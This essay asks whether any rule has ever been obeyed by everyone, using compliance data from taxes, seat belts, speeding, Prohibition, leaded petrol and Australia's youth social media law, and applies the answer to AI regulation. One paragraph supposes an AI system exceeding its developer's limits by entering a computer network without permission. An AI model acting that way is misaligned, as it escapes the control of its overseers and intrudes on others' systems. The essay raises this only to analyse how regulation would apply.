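# Has Any Regulation Ever Been Followed by Everyone, and What Does the Answer Mean for Regulating AI?

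## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, treaties and binding standards by which governments limit how people build, sell and use AI systems. Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Only a few companies have built such systems, because doing so takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Some proposals would therefore regulate AI by controlling the chips that supply compute.

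One objection applies to every proposal of this kind. People break rules, the objection goes, and with AI a single rule-breaker is one too many. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The historical premise: no population has ever followed a rule without exception.
2. The single-violator premise: rules on AI fail unless everyone follows them, since one AI outside the rules could do the harm that the rules exist to prevent.
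3. The conclusion: rules on AI will fail.

Neither premise is enough to establish the conclusion on its own. People often break the laws against theft and drunk driving, but hardly anyone concludes that legislatures should repeal them, because each crash a law prevents is a gain even if other people still drive drunk. If AI harms worked the same way, a rule that most developers followed would achieve much of its purpose. If the single-violator premise were true and AI rules did need everyone to comply, but everyone had kept several rules in the past, regulators would have a demanding target and some precedents to copy, and failure would not be certain.

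Even the two together leave gaps. The argument draws a conclusion about the future from a premise about the past, so its strength depends on how closely AI rules resemble older rules. "Fail" could also mean either that the rules prevent nothing or that they hold off the harm for ten years and then stop working. Whether one violator is enough depends on the mathematics of many actors and on weakest-link problems, in which the least compliant actor determines the outcome.

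### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the motive. A driver who keeps to the speed limit because his car can't go any faster complies as fully as one who does so out of respect for the law. The compliance rate is the share of the people, firms, states or acts under a rule that conform to it. Universal compliance means that no one bound by the rule violates it during the period in question. Near-universal compliance means a measured rate of about 98% or more or, among states, no more than a handful of known violators. The 98% threshold is only a convention.

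Effectiveness, or whether a rule achieves its purpose, is separate from compliance. The legal scholar Timothy Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, defines it causally, as the extent to which a law changes a state's behaviour from what it would have been without the law. A rule can therefore have high compliance and low effectiveness, or the reverse.

High compliance with little effect is common in treaties, because states write the rules that bind them and can write easy ones. The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Meyer points out that Russia's emissions had already fallen a long way by the time it ratified, because the Soviet economy had collapsed in the meantime. Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) gives the example of whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at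 roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. The same problem arises in domestic law. Oxford Law Blogs' *To Make Regulation Work, Build Better Compliance* (2023) notes that air pollution in the United States fell sharply under environmental regulation, but that the country was also moving from manufacturing to services, which can account for some of the fall.

A rule can also have a large effect when compliance is low. Meyer suggests that this may be true of human rights treaties: many parties fall short of the standard at any given moment, but their conduct may be better than it would have been without the treaty, and improving. He does not measure this effect. If he is right, a low compliance rate is poor evidence that a rule does nothing.

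Meyer reports that Peter Spiro coined the term "Perfect Compliance Fallacy" for inferring from individual violations that international law in general is ineffective. The objection to AI regulation resembles this inference, but the inference is a fallacy only where violations do limited damage. A rule could change the conduct of nearly every AI developer in the world, and so be highly effective in Meyer's causal sense, yet still miss its purpose if the one remaining developer built the system that did the harm. The single-violator premise is that AI carries this risk. The premise may be false, but it is a claim about AI and its dangers, so pointing to the general fallacy does not refute it.

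### What to count

The meaning of "everyone" depends on which population is counted. Suppose a country bans a pesticide that three factories make and a million farmers use. If the three factories stop production, compliance among makers is 100%, but thousands of farmers may keep spraying old stock. If 188 of the 190 states in a treaty keep it, the compliance rate is 98.9%, but that is less reassuring if the two violators are the countries with the most to hide. A state can also keep its own promise while some of its citizens privately do what the treaty forbids governments to do.

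A compliance rate can rise from 0% to nearly 100% when we count acts instead of actors. In a town where 10,000 drivers each meet 1,000 red lights a year, there are 10 million occasions to stop. If every driver runs one light a year, drivers stop on 99.9% of those occasions, but it would also be fair to say that nobody follows the rule, since no driver has a clean record. If instead ten drivers run every light they meet and the rest run none, the town has the same 10,000 violations and the same 99.9% rate by occasion, but now 99.9% of drivers comply fully.

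The length of the period matters in a similar way, since a longer period gives each person more chances to break the rule. In a well-known remark about international law, which Meyer quotes, Louis Henkin allows for all of these exceptions by using "almost" four times, once for each kind. His claim is that nearly every country follows nearly all the principles of international law, and keeps nearly all its own commitments, nearly all the time.

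The choice of population matters for AI. The most familiar evidence for the historical premise comes from rules on millions of individuals, such as speed limits and taxes, whereas a rule on frontier AI might bind a few dozen companies or the governments of a few dozen states. The chance of at least one violator grows with the number of actors, so violations among ten million motorists are weak evidence about whether twenty firms would all comply. The single-violator premise concerns actors and the seriousness of what they do. A 99.9% compliance rate, measured by acts, would therefore not be reassuring if the remaining 0.1% included the one training run that mattered.

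### What legal philosophers require of a legal order

Philosophers of law have long asked how much disobedience there can be before a legal system no longer counts as one, and the main answers all allow for some.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), separated a norm's validity, meaning its binding force, from its efficacy, meaning whether people obey it and courts apply it. A law against theft still binds the thief who gets away. It remains valid as long as the legal order it belongs to is efficacious "by and large", though a single norm can lapse if it goes without effect for long enough. Kelsen also held that a norm must be possible to break. An order to which conduct always conformed would amount, in his words, to "You ought to do what you actually do", and there is no point in prescribing what the laws of nature make happen anyway.

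Kelsen's argument shows that violation must be possible, which does not prove the historical premise. He then treats an order that people never violate as one that they could not violate. But a village could go fifty years without a murder while every villager remained able to commit one, and the law against murder would still mean something. Kelsen is also discussing a whole legal order, and people could follow one rule in it perfectly while often breaking others.

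H. L. A. Hart, in "The Foundations of a Legal System", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), named two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a legal system to exist. The population must generally obey the valid rules, for any reason, and officials must accept, as a common standard, the system's tests for what counts as law. Private citizens have to meet only the first condition, which Hart describes as obedience by "the bulk of the population", without setting a percentage. A particular rule may still be valid when people disregard it. An observer would conclude that the system had ceased to exist only if disregard of the rules as a whole were general and lasting.

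Kelsen considers a norm effective if people obey it or if courts punish those who don't, whereas Hart counts only obedience. Thomas Adams, in *The Efficacy Condition*, mostly sides with Kelsen. He observes that the United States imprisons a larger share of its people than other countries do, yet nobody concludes that its legal system is failing. He also uses speed limits to show that rules can exist without everyone obeying them, since the motorway still has rules even though many drivers break the limit.

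So the certainty that somebody will break a rule is no objection to making it law. A critic of AI regulation can accept this and keep most of their argument, because the philosophers were asking what makes a rule law, while the critic is asking whether the rule will prevent a disaster. For Kelsen, a law can also be effective because violators are punished, and much of ordinary law works this way, by fining polluters or jailing thieves after the fact. But if the single-violator premise is true and one violator is enough to cause a disaster, punishing an AI developer afterward is too late to prevent it.

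### Why one can refute universal compliance but hardly prove it

A single violation refutes the claim that everyone followed a rule. Proving the claim requires checking everyone the rule binds, over the whole period, with nobody successfully hiding a violation. The premise that no rule has ever been followed by everyone is almost certainly false if taken literally, because four card players have surely got through an evening without cheating. The premise is more worth debating for large populations and long periods. It is hard to refute there, because a counterexample requires showing that nobody broke the rule across millions of opportunities to do so. The lack of a proven case of perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence that no such case exists, and it doesn't show how close some rules have come.

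Statisticians can calculate how high the violation rate could be even when inspectors find no violations. Suppose inspectors check n people at random and find none. If the true violation rate is p, the probability that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest p compatible with that result satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For n above about 30, the solution is very close to 3/n, which is why statisticians call it the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, restated it for surgeons reporting operations without complications. For published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost life or limb to an injured blood vessel, they calculated that the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in the most reassuring series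 and 12 in 100 in the least.

By the same rule, if inspectors visit 300 people at random and all 300 comply, the violation rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. In a population of 10 million, that would be 100,000 violators. If 30,000 inspections found no violations, the upper limit would fall to 0.01%, which still allows 1,000 violators. To be 95% confident of catching a single violator among 10 million people, inspectors would have to visit 9.5 million of them.

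Those figures assume that an inspection always detects a violation. If inspectors miss half of all violations, the upper limit after 300 clean visits doubles to about 2%, or 200,000 people. The calculation also assumes random selection, and records of wrongdoing are seldom random. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, illustrate the problem with burglary figures drawn from insurance claims. Households too poor to buy insurance file no claims, so the data show them with zero burglaries even if they are burgled often. Basiri and Brunsdon conclude that some zeros are real and others result from people being left out of the data. The problem is worse for a regulator who relies on self-reports, because violators have a reason to stay out of the data.

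When a rule binds states, concealment is a bigger obstacle to measuring compliance than sampling, because there are fewer than 200 states and an inspectorate could in principle visit every one. Raustiala records that compliance with the whaling quotas looked nearly perfect until evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have exceeded its quotas substantially. An observer who had surveyed every party to the treaty and trusted their reports would have found universal compliance, probably wrongly.

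There are so few frontier AI developers that checking whether all of them follow a rule is conceivable, as it never was for motorists. But a record with no violations is only as reliable as the verification behind it, meaning the inspections, measurements and records that others use to check compliance.

### Three meanings of "a single unregulated AI"

The single-violator premise speaks of one AI outside the rules, and people use that phrase for three quite different situations.

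A developer may violate nothing because the law doesn't apply to it. It may work in a country that has not joined a treaty, or its system may be too small for a statute to cover. Every actor that the rule binds could comply, and the unregulated AI would still exist. The historical premise is irrelevant in this case, because the problem is which states join and which systems the law includes.

A developer bound by the law may break it, openly or in secret. One example is a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the parties to an agreement that forbids it. The historical record of compliance is most directly relevant to violations of either kind, which are also what inspections and penalties can address.

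An AI system may also exceed the limits its own developer set, for instance by entering a computer network without permission. The developer may have obeyed every applicable law and may not know what has happened. This is more like a chemical leak from a licensed plant than like smuggling, so evidence about why people pay their taxes has little bearing on it. Whether it is also a legal violation depends on how legislators draft the rule. If the law requires developers to keep their systems within set limits, the developer violates it whenever this happens. If developers only have to test their systems and report the results, one could comply fully even though nobody controls its AI.

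## Compliance measured in whole national populations

Officials and researchers have measured how well whole populations follow a few ordinary rules, using roadside observers, traffic sensors, random audits, surveys and death records. Compliance ranges from almost complete to well under half. The methods count different things, such as people, vehicles, dollars or accounts, so any ranking of the rules by compliance is approximate.

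### Which side of the road to drive on

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, a day known as Dagen H, for *högertrafik* ("right-hand traffic"). About 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. The government kept most private cars off the roads that night. The remaining vehicles stopped at 4:50, crossed to the other side, waited, and drove on at 5:00. People who had voted against the change drove on the right from then on.

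They did so because the rule is self-enforcing: each person gains by following it once others do. Oncoming drivers pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Even a Swede who preferred the left had no reason to keep driving there once everyone else had switched. The hard part for the government was getting everyone to switch at the same moment. After that, the police had little to do, because anyone who drove on the wrong side risked a head-on collision.

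Some people still drive the wrong way. The US National Transportation Safety Board, in *Wrong-Way Driving* (2012), counted roughly 360 deaths a year from wrong-way collisions on American divided highways, and more than half of the wrong-way drivers were drunk. These drivers were drunk or lost rather than trying to gain something, and a strong incentive to follow a rule doesn't stop people from breaking it unknowingly.

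Crash records leave out wrong-way trips that end harmlessly, so nobody knows what share of drivers keep to the correct side of the road. The share must be very high, because if one driver in 1,000 kept to the wrong side, a commuter who passed 1,000 oncoming cars a day would meet one head-on daily, on average.

### Leaded petrol

For most of the twentieth century, refiners added a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust poisoned people, especially children. On 30 August 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme announced that no country still sold leaded petrol for cars. Service stations in Algeria, the last country to sell it, had stopped in July.

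The phase-out of leaded petrol depended very little on drivers. Governments told refiners to stop adding lead, and once the refiners had stopped, drivers could no longer buy leaded petrol. This is upstream control, which means regulating the few makers or sellers of a product instead of its many users. The world has more than a billion motor vehicles but only several hundred oil refineries, and by the end very few companies made the lead additive. The treaty that protects the ozone layer also relies on upstream control, since a few chemical companies made most of the gases it restricts.

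The United States had earlier left part of the choice to drivers. From the mid-1970s most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so they had to run on unleaded petrol. Filling stations kept selling leaded petrol for older cars at a lower price, and some owners of new cars bought it anyway, using a funnel or widening the filler pipe to fit the larger nozzle. In the early 1980s Environmental Protection Agency inspectors found signs of this in roughly one in ten of the cars they checked. Drivers could no longer do this once leaded petrol was off the market.

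Regulating suppliers instead of users gives the regulator fewer opponents, but each has more to lose and more money to resist with. The worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol took decades, and in 2010 Innospec, a major maker of the lead additive, admitted in American and British courts that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales.

The United Nations announcement is also a limited measure of compliance. It is a count of countries whose service stations sell leaded petrol, so it can't rule out an illegal batch somewhere. It covers only road vehicles, and many small piston-engined aircraft still legally burn leaded fuel.

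### Seat belts

A seat belt takes a second to fasten and mainly protects the person wearing it, yet nearly 9% of Americans in front seats don't wear one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, measures this every year by sending observers to randomly chosen roads. In June 2025 they looked at 143,212 people at 1,624 sites and noted whether a shoulder belt appeared to cross each person's body. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports 91.3% belt use, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.2% to 93.0%. The observers don't stop cars or ask questions, so the figure doesn't depend on people reporting their own belt use honestly.

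The headline figure probably overstates belt use a little. Observers work only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., and they started immediately after Click It or Ticket, the annual enforcement campaign. The survey covers only front seats, and NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026) records lower use in the back. The figure also isn't purely a compliance rate, because New Hampshire has no seat-belt law for adults. And because it is a snapshot, it can't show whether the same 9% of people never wear a belt or a much larger group sometimes forgets.

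Seat belt use is slightly higher in states with stricter enforcement. In states where police can stop a car solely because someone is unbelted, 91.9% of occupants wear belts, compared with 88.7% in states with weaker laws or none. The states differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. The gap between vehicle types is larger, with belt use at 85.6% in pickup trucks and 93.3% in vans and sport utility vehicles.

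The people who go without belts account for a large share of deaths. In 2024, when 8.8% of front-seat occupants were unbelted, they made up 39.7% of the front-seat occupants who died in daytime crashes. Part of the reason is simply that belts work: NHTSA estimates that they cut the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45%. But that can't account for all of it. If belted and unbelted people had equally severe crashes equally often, the unbelted share of deaths would be

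0.088 ÷ (0.088 + 0.912 × 0.55) ≈ 15%.

The actual share is more than twice as high, which suggests that people who don't wear belts also have more crashes, or worse ones. A compliance rate of 91% therefore understates the remaining danger, because the other 9% are not a random sample of drivers.

### Federal income tax

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, measures compliance in dollars. It defines the voluntary compliance rate as the tax people pay voluntarily and on time, divided by all the tax they truly owe (IRS, 2019). According to the latest figures, in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (IRS, 2024), Americans owed $4,635 billion for 2022 and paid $3,939 billion of it, or 85.0%, voluntarily and on time. Late payments and enforcement brought in another $90 billion, which raised the share paid to 86.9% and left $606 billion unpaid.

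Most of the missing money comes from people leaving income off their returns or overstating deductions. The IRS (2023) attributed $542 billion of the $688 billion gap for 2021 to underreporting on returns filed on time. Failure to file accounted for $77 billion, and failure to pay correctly reported tax for $68 billion.

Nobody can observe the tax that people truly owe, so the IRS estimates it. For individuals, it audits a random sample of returns and adjusts the results upwards for income that its auditors probably missed. The adjustment relies on a statistical model, and money hidden abroad or earned in cash is hard for any model to capture. The estimated total of unpaid tax includes honest mistakes as well as cheating.

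The figure for 2022 is a projection that largely applies older compliance rates to newer totals, so its match with the 85.0% in the IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same. But the agency's estimates for earlier years, back to 2001, were between 82.3% and 83.8%, so its methods have long produced similar answers.

The national average combines very different rates for different kinds of income. American employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them. The agency estimates that misreporting of wages in 2014–2016 came to about 1% of the amount that people should have reported. The rate was about 6% for interest, dividends and other income that a third party reports but doesn't withhold tax from, and about 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as a self-employed plumber's earnings or rent from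 a flat.

The law, the tax agency and the country are the same in all three cases, and one person may have all three kinds of income on a single return. The difference is whether anyone else has told the IRS about the money. If a nurse leaves her salary off her return, the IRS's computers will detect the mismatch with the hospital's form, but if the plumber leaves out a cash job, there may be no other record of it. People who want to evade tax may also seek out cash work, so the contrast may overstate the effect of reporting. However, Kleven and colleagues (2011) found a similar contrast in a Danish experiment with random audits.

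Withholding resembles upstream control because the IRS can concentrate on employers, who are far fewer than workers, usually keep accounts, and gain little by understating one employee's pay. Withholding works less well when the employer and the worker both want to hide the wage, as when a builder pays his labourers in cash. Both may then leave the wage out of their records.

### Speed limits

The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) reports that 43% of cars exceeded the speed limit on 30 mph roads and 44% did so on motorways in 2024. Far fewer were more than 10 mph over the limit, with 4% on 30 mph roads and 7% on motorways.

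The department takes these figures from 78 automatic sensors in the road surface. It selects places where drivers are free to choose their speed, away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the figures are higher than they would be for the whole road network. For a study of obedience, they are more interesting than figures for the whole network because they show how people drive when neither the road nor a visible camera slows them down.

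On single-carriageway roads with a 60 mph limit, only 9% of cars exceed it. The average speed at the department's sensors on those roads is 51 mph, and most drivers probably don't want to go faster than 60. Compliance is high there for much the same reason as it appeared to be under the whaling quotas. By contrast, 76% of cars were speeding at the few sensors on 20 mph roads, though the department warns that these sites tend to be through routes and don't represent 20 mph streets in general.

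Lorries give the best evidence of what restrains drivers. British law requires heavy goods vehicles to carry a device that limits their speed to 56 mph. This is below their legal maximum on motorways, where 2% of articulated lorries break the limit. The device cannot prevent speeding on 30 mph roads, where 34% of articulated lorries break the limit. The two groups are largely the same kind of driver in the same kind of vehicle, so training or respect for the law can hardly explain a seventeenfold difference. The Department for Transport suggests that the limiters may be responsible for the low motorway figure.

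These rates count vehicles passing a sensor, so the share of drivers who ever speed must be higher. In a survey by the road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart, described in Road Safety GB's *Number of drivers given points for speeding at its highest*, 61% of respondents admitted to breaking a 30 mph limit in the previous 12 months. The true share was presumably higher, because some respondents would have forgotten or chosen not to admit it. The authorities punish far fewer drivers than that. In 2025, 939,519 drivers received penalty points for speeding on roads other than motorways. A driver can speed for years without passing a camera and save a few minutes on each trip.

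### Alcohol under Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks, but not drinking them. Once the trade was illegal, the government lost the tax records economists normally use to calculate how much a country drinks, so later researchers had to infer consumption.

Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated how much people drank during Prohibition from four consequences of heavy drinking: deaths from liver cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They used data from before and after Prohibition, when reliable alcohol sales figures existed, to estimate how each measure varied with consumption. They then used the deaths, admissions and arrests of the 1920s to calculate how much people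 had probably drunk.

They estimated that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to about 60–70% over the next several years. After repeal, it stayed near that level at first and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

Each of the four measures has its own weakness. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, so a death in 1922 partly reflects drinking in 1912. Bootleg alcohol was sometimes poisonous, so a person could die of it without drinking more than before. Arrests depend on how keen the police are to make them. Miron and Zwiebel used several measures because a distortion in one need not affect the others. The general pattern of a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery is more reliable than any single percentage.

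Their estimates include legal drinking, so they are not a compliance rate. Americans could drink what they had stored before the ban, and doctors could prescribe whiskey. But stored alcohol and prescriptions could not have sustained drinking at 60% of the old level for years, so illegal manufacture and sale must have been enormous. The law still had some effect, at least early on. Its effect by 1933 is less clear, because consumption didn't jump when the ban ended, although the Depression had also left people with less money to spend on drink.

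Prohibition was also a form of upstream control, because it targeted makers and sellers. It closed the large breweries and distilleries, but a very large number of hidden producers replaced the small number of licensed ones. Upstream control worked on petrol because motorists can't refine their own, whereas anyone with sugar, yeast and a boiler can make spirits. Smugglers could also bring in more from Canada and the Caribbean.

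### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has concentrated on ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. In theory this is an extreme form of upstream control, because the regulator polices ten services rather than every child under 16.

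According to the first official figures, published in the regulator eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March. These figures count accounts rather than children, and one child may have had several, including some that had been idle for years. The figures also come from the platforms themselves.

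Surveys of families show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compared children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the restrictions with a follow-up sample three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that 81.5% of the 803 children in the follow-up still used a restricted platform, with or without an account, down from 85.9%. Watching videos without logging in doesn't breach the law, so this usage figure measures the law's effect rather than disobedience.

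Parents reported a larger drop in account ownership than children did. When eSafety surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in early 2026, they reported that the share of children with accounts had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. That is a fall of more than a third, compared with about a fifth in the survey of children. The age groups differ slightly, but another likely reason is that parents became less aware of their children's use. According to eSafety, among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the law took effect. Some of the drop that parents reported may therefore reflect children not telling them.

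Independent studies are no more encouraging. According to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*, University of Newcastle researchers writing in *The BMJ* followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. Three months after the law took effect, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. In June, AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported a survey by the research company Pureprofile that put continued access at 78%. Thorbecke's *Banning kids from social media is only half a solution* cites usage data from the parental-control company Qustodio showing that children aged 10 to 12 were using TikTok more than before, though the data cover only families that use Qustodio's software.

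Children who kept their accounts mostly did so easily. Half of them (50.2%) told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said that it had estimated their age wrongly. The most common trick was to list an age of 16 or over, which 37.1% reported. Few used technical workarounds. The regulator also found that some platforms let a child repeat the same age check until the result was 16 or over.

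The children aren't breaking any law, and it is still undecided whether the platforms are. By March 2026 the regulator had opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it stresses that the number of accounts doesn't settle whether a company took reasonable steps. A court could in principle find that all ten platforms had complied even though hundreds of thousands of children kept their accounts. Courts were due to hear legal challenges to the rule in November 2026.

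Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found that 82% of Australian adults favour restricting children's access, so lack of public support is not the problem. The government has since doubled the maximum fine for platforms. The survey results on compliance come from the law's first six months, and larger fines or better age checks could change them.

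A refiner who stops adding lead to petrol stops for every customer at once, but a social media company has to keep serving adults while excluding children. It must therefore sort its users one by one, and a 14-year-old who wants to stay has a strong reason to lie. The company also loses a user each time it correctly excludes a child. Upstream control is much weaker when the firm still supplies the product to some people and has to judge who they are.

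### What separates the obeyed rules from the disobeyed ones

Much of the variation in compliance comes from differences in what a person gains by breaking the rule, how easily others can see the violation, and how many people or organizations the authorities have to police.

| Rule | Best available measure | Gain from breaking it | Who can see a violation | Whom the authorities police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
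| Side of the road | No measured rate, but violations are very rare | None, and great danger | Every oncoming driver | Hardly anyone |
| No lead in petrol for cars | No country with legal sales | Cheaper fuel production | Anyone who tests the fuel | Refiners and importers |
| US seat belts | 91.3% of front-seat occupants | A little comfort | Police at the roadside | Each occupant |
| US income tax | 85.0% of tax due | Money | The IRS for wages, often nobody for cash | Employers for wages, each taxpayer for the rest |
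| British speed limits | 57% of cars on 30 mph roads | A few minutes | Cameras and patrols | Each driver |
| Prohibition | Drinking at 60–70% of its earlier level | Large profits | Neighbours and customers, who often kept quiet | Countless small producers and sellers |
| Australian age limit | 42.1% of children aged 10–15 still with accounts | Users for the platform, contact with friends for the child | The platform, if it checks | Ten main platforms, each sorting its users |

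People sometimes break a rule even when they gain little by it, as seat belts show. Visibility seems to matter more in some cases. Wages and cash earnings are equally tempting to hide, but people misreport wages far less, and wages are the income that a third party reports. A physical limit can raise compliance further, as it does for lorries on motorways. But these are only seven rules, and they differ in many other ways, so it's impossible to say how much each feature contributes.

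None of the seven has a verified record of zero violations. Leaded petrol comes closest when we count countries with legal sales rather than litres of fuel. These cases are consistent with the historical premise, read strictly, but they contradict the idea that every population has a fixed share of rule-breakers. American taxpayers misreport about 1% of their wages but over half of the income that nobody else reports to the tax authority. British lorry drivers often speed in towns but almost never on the motorway.

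## Experiments on why people and firms comply

Wages and cash earnings differ in more than who reports them, so the gap in compliance between them doesn't prove that reporting is the cause. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same, or find a case where a government did so for its own reasons.

### Information and the chance of detection

Economists usually model tax evasion as a gamble. Suppose a taxpayer hides income on which she owes $1 of tax. If nobody notices, she keeps the dollar. If the tax agency finds out, she pays the dollar after all, plus a fine of f dollars. If the probability of detection is p, her expected gain is

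(1 − p) × 1 − p × f = 1 − p(1 + f).

Cheating on taxes saves money on average whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below 1/(1 + f), where f is the fine as a multiple of the tax evaded. If the fine equals the tax, the threshold is 50%. Tax agencies in rich countries audit only a small percentage of returns, so by this arithmetic most people should cheat, yet they pay most of what they owe. They may be honest, or the real chance of detection may be far higher than the audit rate because the agency already knows what most people earn.

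In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested these explanations on a representative sample of over 40,000 tax filers in Denmark. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, the tax agency sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. A comparison group received no letter.

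The auditors found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported. In the working-paper version, Kleven and colleagues (2010) estimated the rate at 0.3%, compared with 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%.

The letters provide cleaner evidence about detection because recipients were chosen at random. Everyone faced the same tax rates and fines, but people who received a letter reported more of the income that no third party reports. The effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People whom the agency had audited the year before also reported more.

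NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the working paper, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment, which randomized audits and letters but not types of income. The 37% figure is also probably too low, since auditors can't trace every cash payment. Even so, some Danes presumably declared income they could have hidden safely, which the gamble model can't explain.

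### Behaviour without any penalty

Until late 2002, police in New York could ticket the cars of United Nations diplomats, but diplomatic immunity meant that nothing happened to those who didn't pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used city records from November 1997 to November 2005 to count the unpaid tickets of missions from 149 countries, which had about 1,700 diplomats in total at the start. By the end of 2002, diplomats had run up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

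Penalties alone don't explain compliance, because diplomats who faced none still differed widely by country in how often they parked illegally. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each a year, about one for every working day, and Egypt's averaged 141, while Norway's, Sweden's and Canada's had none or almost none. Fisman and Miguel compared these numbers with an index of each country's corruption as perceived by experts and investors. In their statistical model, a change from Nigeria's score to Norway's is associated with about 80% fewer unpaid tickets. They conclude that diplomats brought their home countries' norms with them.

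The index leaves a lot unexplained, though. Its raw correlation with tickets per diplomat is only about 0.18, and Kuwait, the worst offender, had a better than average score. Some of the good records also overstate compliance, because the data include only unpaid tickets. Turkey's diplomats often parked illegally, but the country has a zero because they paid their fines.

Good norms also weakened over time. Diplomats collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few. Fisman and Miguel suggest that newcomers gradually learned they could get away with not paying.

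In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city first made an example of 30 countries. Unpaid tickets then fell by about 98%. The average mission's total fell from roughly 196 a year to 4, and Kuwait's fell from 249 per diplomat to 0.15. Congress had also authorized a harsher penalty, deducting unpaid fines from a country's foreign aid, but the government never used it.

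The new penalty applied to every mission at once, so there is no comparison group. Tickets had also fallen a year earlier, after the attack on the World Trade Center. But the drop after the new penalty was so large and sudden that it is hard to explain by anything other than the loss of plates. Fisman and Miguel estimate that tickets fell by more than 90% even counting paid ones, so the drop wasn't just diplomats starting to pay. Most of the diplomats who had been parking illegally must have stopped, unless the police had become much less willing to ticket them.

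### A fine that increased violations

A penalty can be worse than none, contrary to what the New York case might suggest. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found this in *A Fine is a Price*, a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Research assistants recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week to the sixteenth, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four charged nothing.

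| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine than on the explanation many readers favour, that parents stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for the extra time. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the centre announced a fine, parents could infer that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, less than the 15 to 20 shekels a babysitter charged for an hour. They still knew this after the fine was cancelled,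 which would explain why lateness stayed high.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the result, even though the sample was only ten centres. A reader's comment quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, fairly objects that lateness varied widely between centres and that four weeks is a short baseline. But lateness rose more in each of the six centres with a fine than in any of the four without. If the fine had no effect, the chance that a random draw would pick exactly those six is 1 in 210.

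*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported the same pattern in another experiment with ten centres, this time with records for each family. The families who had been late most often before the fine also increased their lateness the most. This second study gives more confidence in the result, though less than a study by a different team would.

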